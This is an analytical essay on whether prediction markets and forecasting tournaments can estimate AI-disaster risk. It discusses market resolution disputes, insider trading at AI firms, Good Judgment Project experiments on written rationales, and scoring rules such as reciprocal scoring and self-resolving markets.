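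On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether an event meets the written rules. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and anyone can dispute it. Holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on disputed outcomes, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners. Each voter therefore has a financial reason to vote with the majority, and the designers expect the majority to choose the truth because it is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on.

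Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which voting to settle a market failed. In March 2025, traders holding "Yes" shares on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States called for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away. Voters normally follow Polymarket's recommendation, but an employee only recommended "No" with two minutes left. This was too late to change the result, so Polymarket switched its recommendation to "Yes", which won with 99% of the vote.

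More often the rules are ambiguous. American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but Polymarket resolved its market on whether the United States would invade the country to "No" because the rules required an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory. Traders also bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket's own American exchange would go live in 2025, then argued over whether opening it to a small group of testers counted, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

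AI disasters would lead to such disputes. If criminals used an AI system to write the code that shut down a power grid, but chose the target and launched the attack themselves, some traders would call the attack AI-driven and others would call it an ordinary crime with a new tool. The exchange could avoid the argument by accepting only the conclusion of an official investigation, but the investigation might finish after the contract expires, and its staff would decide who gets paid. Another Polymarket market, on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War. Someone changed the map shortly before resolution to show a Russian advance that had not happened, and the false map determined the payout. The institute called the change unapproved and fired a member of staff.

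Exchanges have tried to write clearer rules, and Astral Codex Ten suggests having language models list every awkward case beforehand. *Can prediction markets pass the institutional sniff test?* (Dave, Li and Newman, 2026) argues that regulated financial firms also need credible methods for deciding outcomes before they can use these contracts. But a rule that makes an AI contract easier to settle often makes it less relevant. A minister worried about AI weakening the power grid would get limited use from a contract that pays only if a named agency uses the words "caused by AI".

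### A likely event or an imminent one

Even when everyone agrees on what counts, a price combines a judgement about whether an event will happen with one about when. One week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of a strike at 20% by that date, 63% by the end of March and 75% by the end of the year. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, call such a set of contracts a deadline ladder. Someone who saw only the 20% contract would not have known that traders expected a strike later.

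Dividing the prices separates the two judgements. Traders gave a strike this year a 75% chance, and if it came, they gave it a 20 ÷ 75, or 27%, chance of coming by 28 February. The logarithmic score divides in the same way. If we ignore the few earlier deadlines that week, the forecast's score, in bits, was

log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27 = −0.4 − 1.9 = −2.3.

Zero would be perfect, so most of the error was in the timing.

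Fan and colleagues applied this method to 282 ladders on geopolitical conflicts and found that only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. They also examined 208 unscheduled conflict events, such as strikes, and found that the price was above 50% one day before the first public report in only 56% of cases. For 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions, prices pointed to the right outcome every time.

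These results make Polymarket's own accuracy figures look less impressive. In March 2025 the company reported that prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before resolution. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets have resolved "No", so a forecaster who gave every event a 1% chance would have been on the right side 74% of the time without predicting any of the events that happened. Fan and colleagues recommend that exchanges also report how many of the events that happened had prices above 50%, and that they estimate near-term risk from the whole ladder, because warnings of an event within seven days were more often right when based on it.

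A sponsor could open a series of contracts on whether an AI disaster will happen by 2028, 2031, 2035 or 2050. The 2050 contract would supply the estimate of whether a disaster will happen at all, but its price would be the least reliable because it would tie up traders' money for the longest. An expert panel avoids this problem because its members are asked separately whether a disaster will happen and when.

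### Insiders at AI companies

Some people know in advance when an event will happen. Fan and colleagues cite reports that six new accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on the strike on Iran in the hours before it happened, mostly on the contract for 28 February. Staff at an AI company may similarly know the date of a release, or that a model has failed a safety test.

The documented cases of suspected insider trading involving AI companies concern products. In early December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. The trades looked suspicious but did not prove that the account owners worked at OpenAI.

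The launch of OpenAI's browser attracted larger bets. Thirteen accounts with no previous activity, all opened within 40 hours of the launch, bet a total of $309,486 on its date. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* takes these figures from the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI's products in 60 accounts. OpenAI later fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, told staff about the dismissal in a message, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades.

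In the largest case involving a technology company, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering. They allege that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket using confidential data from "Year in Search", Google's annual list of popular searches (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates event contracts in the United States, filed a civil case on the same day, 27 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*). The engineer was based in Switzerland, and the law firm Debevoise concludes that the authorities believe they can pursue such trading anywhere in the world (*DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge*, 2026).

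### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI forbids its employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets. The Information reports that more companies are extending their share-trading rules to cover prediction markets. Kalshi also punishes insiders. Fortune (2026) reported that it gave a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast a two-year suspension and a $20,000 fine over about $4,000 of trades on his employer's videos, and that the employer fired him.

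Anonymous accounts make such rules hard to enforce. On 23 November 2026 the CFTC announced new reporting requirements for event contracts that traders back fully with cash (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The new system starts on 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). Investigators could then check the names of winning traders against a company's staff list.

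Another rule may affect which AI contracts exchanges can offer. On 4 December the CFTC approved a final rule on "public interest determinations" (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026)). It covers how the commission will judge contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts, and takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). Contracts on AI-driven cyberattacks or autonomous weapons have an obvious connection with that list, unlike a contract on which laboratory has the best model. The commission might therefore examine most closely the contracts most useful to a minister.

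### Whether to let insiders trade

The argument for insider trading is that it makes prices more accurate. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, has praised the exchange for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". Astral Codex Ten agrees that insiders hurt other traders but help people who only want to read the price. On this view, an engineer who has seen a dangerous model escape its controls should be free to bet on a disaster, because the public would then see the price rise.

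But the other traders may leave. Suppose a dealer thinks a share is worth 50 cents, and one buyer in five is an insider who knows that it will pay $1. To break even, the dealer has to charge 60 cents, gaining 10 cents from each of the four ordinary buyers and losing 40 to the insider. Ordinary traders then pay 60 cents for something worth 50, and many will stop trading. If they all leave, the insider can no longer profit from what she knows.

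The evidence from Polymarket is inconclusive. Fan and colleagues found that a small group of large accounts earned most of the profits from timing, but that these accounts' trades did not help predict whether an event would happen within days, after controlling for current prices. Whatever the group knew was either already reflected in the price or too weak a signal to use. Qin and Yang found larger forecasting errors in markets with more one-sided trading, which economists often take as a sign of informed traders. The larger errors could mean that insiders drive other traders away, or that one-sided trading is more common on questions that are hard to predict.

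Insiders can also change the outcome. An employee who has bet on a release date may be able to delay the release, and one who has bet on an AI-driven attack could profit by leaving a flaw open. Their trades can reveal secrets too. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, argues that they broadcast military plans to the world. Similarly, a sudden rise in the price of a contract on attacks against one country's power grid could alert criminals to a weakness before the grid's operators know what to repair.

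The bigger problem for a minister is that the engineer's bet would not show which model had failed or how. The engineer would also be risking a well-paid job for what might be a few thousand dollars, so legal permission alone would probably not persuade her to trade. A sponsor could add enough money to the market to make the bet worthwhile, but offering the same sum as a reward for reporting the failed test would also get the sponsor the evidence.

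## What written reasons add: experiments on accountability, teamwork and the text itself

An engineer who reports a failed safety test gives a sponsor private evidence, but most forecasters' written reasons mainly explain how they weighed public facts. Writing these reasons may still improve the forecasts of both writer and readers, or it may only make the writer's forecast easier to accept. Much of the evidence on this question comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran experiments on its own forecasters.

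### Rewarding the reasons instead of the result

In the project's fourth season, from August 2014 to June 2015, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to be judged on their accuracy, their reasoning or both. About two-thirds worked in teams and the rest worked alone. All chose from the same 137 questions, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015, and all could attach written reasons. The experiment therefore tested the effect of rewarding good reasons, and cannot show what happens when people write none.

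Everyone first took a 90-minute online course that taught a checklist of good habits, such as finding similar past events and working out how often they had the outcome being forecast. The accuracy group then received Brier scores as questions resolved. The reasoning group received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from ratings by forecasters in another part of the tournament, who scored explanations from 1 to 5 on usefulness and use of the checklist. About 11 people rated a typical explanation, without seeing who wrote it or what probability the writer gave. In the mixed group, accuracy and reasoning counted equally.

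| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2, lower is better) | Share of readings after which the reader changed her own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Mixed | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The reasoning group's average forecast was 19% worse than the accuracy group's. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, a small effect by the usual standards of psychology. Individual forecasters in the two groups differed even less, by 0.018 points, and on another measure of error the researchers could not detect a difference. Individuals in both groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. The researchers suggest that forecasters held accountable for results learn from them, while those held accountable for their method keep following the checklist. Slow feedback may also have contributed.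 The reasoning group received readers' ratings of their own explanations only after the first three months. Until then, they received scores for their habits and examples of good explanations.

In every group, the forecasters who reported using more of the checklist were more accurate. Yet the people with the strongest incentive to use it were the least accurate. A habit can be more common among good forecasters without making those who adopt it more accurate. A sponsor who rewards the outward signs of good reasoning may therefore get more of those signs without much improvement in the reasoning.

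The readers in the table rated the explanations while forecasting the same questions, and could report that an explanation had led them to change a probability. About 85% of these changes improved the reader's forecast, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. Per 1,000 readings, the reasoning group's explanations led to about 90 better forecasts and 16 worse ones, and the accuracy group's to about 70 better and 12 worse. The 85% overstates how much the explanations helped, because the answer to most questions becomes clearer as the deadline approaches, so a reader who changes her forecast for any reason will probably move it the right way.

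The mixed group lost 0.020 points of accuracy in its average forecast, less than two-fifths of the reasoning group's loss, and got about 70% of the reasoning group's extra influence on readers. Its individual members were as accurate as those in the accuracy group. For a ministry that wants a forecast and wants its analysts to learn something, the mixed rule looks best of the three. The researchers tested only a rule that weighted accuracy and reasoning equally, so one that gave accuracy 80% of the weight might do better.

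They also looked at people who received no scores or other feedback. That group's average forecast scored 0.411, against 0.282 for the accuracy-scored comparison group. The people without feedback had also received no training, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because in the main experiment untrained forecasters in the accuracy group did as well as trained ones. However, the two groups were poorly matched, so the comparison can't establish how much better it is to judge people on their reasoning than not to judge them at all.

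### What teams gain by talking

A forecaster can learn from others' numbers without reading their reasons. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports how the project's first season separated the two. The project randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to work in teams of up to 25 that could discuss questions online. The table gives average Brier scores, on the scale of 0 to 2, for individuals trained in probability, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

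| When they made the forecast | Alone | Saw others' forecasts | Team discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Last week | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

In the first week, seeing the numbers brought nearly all of the benefit. Later, discussion added another 0.04. Among people without training, the numbers alone hardly helped at any stage, while discussion improved the last week's score from 0.30 to 0.22. Discussion probably helped more later because team members need time to find facts worth sharing.

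Teams differed from forecasters who saw only numbers in other ways besides sharing reasons, though. They had a shared score to improve, and the project taught them how to explain their forecasts and criticise one another's. Members who commented more were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2, but this may be because keen people both comment more and forecast better.

Discussion can also lead people to copy one another. Suppose 15 forecasters each have a typical error of 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, many cancel out, and the average forecast has a typical error of 20 ÷ √15, or 5.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, because everyone has read the same persuasive comment, the figure is

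20 × √(0.3 + 0.7/15) = 11.8 points.

Even if the discussion also cuts each person's typical error to 15 points, the average forecast will still be off by about 8.8. The group has then become less accurate even though every member has improved. Mellers and colleagues scored individuals, so their results cannot rule this out, although the project's combined team forecasts also did well against its markets. An organiser can reduce the danger with little effort by collecting a private forecast from each person before the discussion starts.

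The teams did worse than people working alone on one question, which asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question and untrained individuals 1.31, the scores that steady forecasts of 15% and 19% would have earned. A gap of about four percentage points, on an event that surprised everyone, is weak evidence of herding.

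A more serious challenge to the team results came ten years later, in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* by Hauenstein and colleagues (2024). Forecasters had chosen which questions to answer and when, so someone who picked easy questions and waited until the answer was nearly clear would look skilled. When the researchers adjusted statistically for these choices, the benefits of teams and training shrank, largely vanished or in some cases reversed.

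The original study partly addressed this objection. It scored people relative to others on the same question, and the benefits remained when it controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of updates. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, also replies that choosing questions and timing well is part of a forecaster's skill. That may be true in a tournament, but a minister needs an answer to her own question on the day she asks it. Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with the critics in which everyone answers every question within the same period, which would settle whether the benefits depend on choosing questions and timing.

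Results for later seasons suggest that the benefit of teamwork depends heavily on the team. In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary teams were only slightly more accurate than individuals in the second and third seasons, while superforecaster teams were much more accurate than either. To test whether talent alone explained this lead, they compared people who had narrowly qualified for an invitation to a superforecaster team with people who had narrowly missed one. The invitation improved accuracy in the following season by 0.265 standard deviations. Since the two groups had been almost equally accurate before, something about the promotion must have helped. It could have been the discussion, the flattering title or the unusually able colleagues.

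Superforecaster teams shared the discussion more evenly than ordinary teams. Their busiest member typically wrote three to six times as many comments on a question as the average member. In ordinary teams, the busiest member wrote at least eight times the average on around half the questions. Teams in which more people commented were more accurate, though the benefit levelled off once about 40% of members commented. Horowitz and colleagues also used software to sort the explanations into 45 topics. In superforecaster teams, explanations that combined a teammate's work with the writer's own analysis were associated with better forecasts. The evidence for this is thin, because one of the two such combinations tested fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

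### What accurate forecasters write

Researchers have measured the quality of rationales by readers' ratings, and have also used software to measure features of the text and compared them with the writer's accuracy. In 2019, forecasters in an IARPA tournament predicted whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range that summer. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017, which points to a comparison class, a set of similar cases from which a reader can estimate how often such events happen.

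Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used 200 rationales from that tournament to train a program to detect comparison classes. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with human judgements. A second program measured two kinds of complexity on a scale of 1 to 7. Dialectical complexity rises when a writer weighs opposing arguments and uses words like "however". Elaborative complexity rises when she adds reasons for the same side and uses words like "moreover".

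They applied these measures to 27,507 rationales from the 2019 tournament and 69,263 from the Good Judgment Project. Writers who used comparison classes were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32 in the two data sets. The correlations for dialectical complexity were 0.20 and 0.28. Longer rationales also correlated with accuracy, but more weakly, and giving many arguments for one side predicted accuracy no better than length did. A correlation of 0.32 means that the measure accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters, and one of 0.18 for about 3%. These figures come from averages over at least ten rationales per person, so a single good paragraph is even weaker evidence that a forecaster is accurate.

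Karvetski and colleagues also tested whether software could tell from a single rationale that a superforecaster had written it. Given one rationale from a superforecaster team and one from an ordinary trained team, their model would correctly pick the superforecaster's about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 64% is probably too high, because they tested the model on the same rationales they had used to build it.

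Text may be more useful for spotting good forecasters early. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) studied 2,284 users of the public site Good Judgment Open. The 500 most accurate wrote longer explanations than the 500 least accurate, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks against 47. They also used more numbers, referred more to the past, quoted more sources and wrote less emotionally. Given everything a person had written, a language model could distinguish the top 200 from the bottom 200 with 77% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 65% when the model had to sort all users into roughly a better and a worse half.

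They then gave the model only each person's first explanation and had it pick 100 people likely to be in the better half. Of those picks, 67 were correct, compared with 62 when people were picked by the score of their first forecast. That score isn't available until the question resolves, whereas the model can judge an explanation immediately, which is useful for a question that resolves in 2050. But the model had learned what good explanations look like from people whose forecasts had already resolved.

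Cautious wording is an unreliable sign of accuracy. On Good Judgment Open, the better forecasters expressed uncertainty more often. Zong and colleagues also compared good and bad company earnings forecasts by each of 19 financial analysts, and found that an analyst's more accurate forecasts came with fewer expressions of uncertainty. It may be that people who express doubt are better forecasters in general, but are most accurate when they are more certain. Karvetski and colleagues found that tentative words predicted accuracy in the 2019 tournament, with a correlation of 0.17, but barely did in the Good Judgment Project.

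### Right for the wrong reasons

All these programs measure how a rationale is written, not whether it is true. A forecaster could cite a false historical rate, add a "however" and get a high score. Her forecast might still be accurate, because errors in her reasons can cancel out. Suppose the true chance of a dangerous AI system arriving within ten years is 80%, and the chance that it would then cause a disaster is 35%. If she puts these at 40% and 70%, she gets the same 28% overall, so scoring her forecast against the final outcome can't reveal either mistake. A minister who relied on her reasons would spend too little on preparing for the system's arrival.

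This is a warning about written reasons but also an argument for asking for them, because critics can correct the two figures only if the forecaster shows them. Organisers can also turn each step into a separate question and score the ones that resolve early. The most accurate forecaster may not be the one who explains best. In a small tournament RAND ran for its forecasting initiative, one participant had the best accuracy score from May to September and another wrote the best rationale in September, according to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*.

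### Reasons written after the number

Another objection is that a forecaster may choose a number by instinct and then look for arguments to support it. The tournaments can't rule this out. On the Good Judgment site, the comment box was below the forecast box, which may have encouraged people to choose the number first.

Some evidence suggests that people describe their own methods badly. In the fourth season, forecasters could tick a box to say they had used a comparison class. Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between these reports and what their program detected in the text. The text also predicted accuracy better than the reports did (0.33 against 0.15). So what a forecaster wrote at the time is a better guide than what she claims about her method, although some people may have ticked the box carelessly.

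A reason that a forecaster writes after choosing her number can still be useful. If she mentions that no launch has happened since 2017, a reader can check the claim and adjust his own forecast, however she arrived at hers. But a minister who disproves her stated reason will expect her forecast to change, and if the reason never supported it, she will just find another one. Organisers could test for this by asking her in advance which events would change her estimate and by how much, then checking whether she changes it when one of them happens. If she had written that a successful AI attack on a power grid would raise her estimate from 10% to 25%, but kept it at 10% after such an attack, readers would know to discount her reasons.

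### Persuasion and effort

An explanation can be more persuasive without being more informative. In the accountability experiment, readers rated the reasoning group's explanations slightly more useful than the accuracy group's, but almost all of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the explanations and the number of checklist items forecasters said they had used. But more accurate forecasters also tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.27, and the reasoning group's extra influence on readers improved more forecasts than it harmed. Those readers were trained forecasters trying to be right, and an official who wants support for a decision she has already made may choose explanations less carefully.

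Good explanations also take time. Karvetski and colleagues looked at trained teams in the fourth season and included only people who wrote reasons regularly. First explanations averaged 54 words in teams without a process score, 68 in the mixed condition and 73 in teams that the project judged on reasoning alone. Writing twenty extra words takes little time, but the research behind a thorough rationale takes far more. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that nearly all tournaments have more than 30 questions, because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. Spending ten hours on each of 30 questions would take 300 hours, more than seven working weeks. A sponsor could avoid much of this work by using many quick questions to find skilled forecasters and then paying them to explain their answers to a few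 important ones.

### From three-month questions to 2050

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions about world politics that stayed open for about three months on average. The accuracy group in the accountability experiment could learn from a steady supply of results, and its lead over the reasoning group grew as the season went on. People forecasting an AI disaster before 2050 won't get results in time to learn from them. Their sponsor can't yet judge them on accuracy, so she loses little by judging them on their reasoning, but she can't count on gaining much either. Forecasts of AI risk may well be both highly random and politically charged. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that making people answer for their judgements generally did not help on tasks with either feature, and sometimes made the judgements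 worse.

The text measures may also work less well on forecasts about AI risk. The program that looks for comparison classes gives weight to words such as "year", "average" and "last". It would probably give a higher score to a rationale that counts past industrial accidents than to one that traces how a new kind of AI system could disable a power grid, even if the accidents have little in common with the new danger. Dialectical complexity depends less on history, since a forecaster can weigh opposing arguments about AI just as they can about North Korea. But no one can yet check whether forecasters who do this are more accurate about 2050.

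Long-range forecasting can have some value. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, though they did not have an advantage on every subject. The researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, whereas AI changes quickly. A panel on AI risk could get some of the benefit of the mixed rule by scoring its members' accuracy on AI questions that resolve within a year and asking outside forecasters to rate the reasons members give for their 2050 forecasts.

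## Paying for explanations that make other people more accurate

When readers rate a rationale, the writer has a reason to please them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes paying the writer for how much more accurate her readers become. A forecaster who knows something others don't could then earn money by explaining it, whereas a trader who explains her reasoning before trading loses most of her profit.

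### Measuring what readers learn

The organisers record a reader's probability before and after he reads a rationale. Once the question resolves, they work out how much his squared error fell. The writer's score is the average over all her readers of

(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + *Δ* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the reader's first probability, *Δ* is the change he made after reading, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

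Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that an AI-driven cyberattack will shut down a power grid this year. He reads a rationale and moves to 35%. If the attack happens, the writer scores

(0.20 − 1)² − (0.35 − 1)² = 0.64 − 0.4225 = 0.2175.

If it doesn't, she scores

0.20² − 0.35² = 0.04 − 0.1225 = −0.0825.

She breaks even on average if the true chance is 27.5%, halfway between his two forecasts, so she expects to gain only if she moves him closer to what she believes. If she believes the chance is 35%, she does best by bringing him to exactly 35%, which earns her 0.0225 on average. If she frightened him into saying 80%, she would lose 0.18 on average. Karger and colleagues write that under this formula "rewards go to educators, not demagogues". A trader who already owns shares does profit from such exaggeration, because she can sell to the people she has alarmed.

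The formula pays a writer for improving a reader's forecast, much as a market scoring rule pays a trader for improving the market's forecast. But organisers would find the scheme harder to run than a market.

One problem is luck. Even if 35% is exactly right, the attack doesn't happen 65% of the time, and the writer of a perfect explanation then loses points. Her score on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.143, more than six times the average reward. Organisers would need about 160 independent questions before such a writer's average was likely to be two standard errors above zero. More readers for the same question would help little, because all their scores depend on the same outcome.

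Dividing the credit is also difficult. Suppose the true chance is 35%, and one rationale moves a reader from 20% to 30% before a second moves him to 35%. On average the first writer earns 0.02 and the second 0.0025, so the first earns eight times as much for a change twice as large. If both rationales contain the same fact, the second writer earns nothing. Organisers could randomise the order, but if a reader reads five rationales before changing his forecast, the organisers cannot tell which one taught him something. A writer who persuades a reader to keep a correct forecast also earns nothing.

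Readers can cheat too. A friend of the writer could falsely enter 0%, read her rationale and then change the forecast to 35%, which would raise her average reward from 0.0225 to 0.1225. A rival could deny her credit by leaving his forecast unchanged until the organisers had recorded it. Paying readers for the accuracy of both forecasts would discourage this but cost more. The Good Judgment Project's accountability experiment recorded when explanations changed readers' forecasts, but it did not reward writers for the improvement, so it can't show how people would write if they were rewarded for it.

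### A supervisor who ignores bare numbers

In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) replace the crowd of readers with one supervisor. Experts report in turn, each able to see the earlier reports, and the supervisor updates her forecast after every report. Once the question resolves, each expert earns the amount by which their report improved the supervisor's logarithmic score, and the supervisor earns more for being more accurate at each step.

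The supervisor needs reasons to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose she starts at 20% and two experts each tell her 33%. She should say 33% if they have read the same leaked report, but 50% if each has separate evidence that doubles the odds. She can't tell which case she is in from the two numbers alone.

But an expert has no reason to write an explanation if the supervisor will respond just as much to her forecast alone. The supervisor must therefore promise to ignore any report without a rationale. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if the supervisor keeps this promise, honest forecasts with honest reasons are an equilibrium. An expert who repeats known facts earns nothing, so experts who know the same fact have a reason to report it early.

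The promise is hard to keep because a supervisor who earns money for accuracy will want to use a bare "60%" if it comes from the best forecaster in the group. Software could reject reports with an empty text box, but it would accept filler, so someone would have to judge what counts as a reason. The proof avoids this problem by treating a rationale as something that reveals exactly which pieces of information an expert shares with others, though few paragraphs of prose do that.

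### Reciprocal scoring

To use either payment rule on forecasts of a disaster before 2050, a sponsor has to wait for the outcome. Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with another group's forecast. Organisers choose people with good forecasting records, divide them into two groups that cannot communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Each person earns more the closer their prediction is to that median, and can learn their score within days.

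Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why teams might answer honestly. If they all expect one another to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on. But they could also agree on a worse answer. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious modelling, and that everyone who does it will reach the same answer, only the 500 million equilibrium remains.

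That second condition looks doubtful for AI risk. Samotsvety's forecasters gave probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 40%, so serious work evidently doesn't lead everyone to similar estimates. A lazy forecaster can also do better than saying zero by copying what a respected panel published last time.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York's Central Park. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups and offered five prizes of $100 in each. One group's prizes went to the people with the best Brier scores, and another's went to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the researchers chose the winners at random. Errors in the table are in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

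| Group | Median error, best guess | Median error, full range of outcomes | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against reality on best guesses. It did somewhat worse when people also had to say how high or low the answer might be, but still achieved about two-thirds of the Brier group's improvement over the control group. This is good evidence that people will make an effort to match a panel they respect.

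This is weaker evidence about 2050. Participants had links to past data on every question but could not see the panel's forecasts, so the easiest way to predict the superforecasters was to predict the oil price. But with AI risk, it is much easier to find out what forecasters think than what will happen.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but their combined median forecasts of total deaths were too low. They forecast 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the true figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes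 reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference was only about 15% on average.

### The dissenter who is right

Suppose an engineer has seen the results of an unpublished safety test and believes the chance of a disaster is 40%. She expects the other group, which doesn't know about the test, to have a median forecast of 10%. If she cares only about the money, she should report 10%, and the sponsor misses the most valuable information in the tournament.

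To address this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the engineer can safely use what she knows. But if each person has only a 1% chance, the whole team misses the fact about 60% of the time. The engineer's best report is then about 22%, even if one discovery would persuade the whole team. For confidential test results, each person's chance is probably below 1%.

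A larger prize can make this worse. In the researchers' model, a forecaster gives weight *α* to being right and weight *π* to the prize, and reports

(*α* × her own estimate + *π* × the average she expects from others) ÷ (*α* + *π*).

With equal weights, the engineer reports 25%. If the sponsor quadruples the prize, she reports 16%. The model's forecasters don't face this conflict, because each receives an unbiased clue and expects the others to end up, on average, where she does. But when a forecaster knows that the others lack her evidence, stronger incentives increase conformity as well as effort. The same problem arises when she has a brilliant argument that most of the others reject, and larger teams don't solve it.

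In 2022 Karger and colleagues acknowledged that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They also proposed asking forecasters, on every long-range question, for both their own probability and their prediction of the other team's median. The engineer could then give 40% as her own probability and 10% as her prediction. Nobody would pay her for the 40% before 2050, but she would lose nothing by stating it, and a minister who saw the gap could ask her about it.

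Reciprocal scoring also changes the incentive to share evidence. If organisers pay by distance from the other team's median and not by rank, the engineer can explain her evidence to her teammates without reducing her own payment. She would even gain if the other team read her explanation, because their median would move towards her estimate. The organisers have to keep the teams from seeing each other's arguments, since two teams that read the same arguments are no longer independent checks on each other, but they can publish the arguments afterwards. To ensure there are arguments to publish, Karger and colleagues would require visible contributions to team discussions and hold contests within each team for the best rationale. Karger and Tetlock put several of these ideas into practice in a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

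### Markets that settle without an outcome

A market can use the same principle, with its own last forecast in place of a second team's median. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability, such as 1 in 60, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few people, say ten, receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

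*r* × ln(*q* ÷ *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)),

where *q* is her forecast, *q*₀ is the one before it and *r* is the final one. Someone who raises the forecast from 20% to 35% scores 0.099 if the market ends at 40%, and −0.093 if it ends at 15%.

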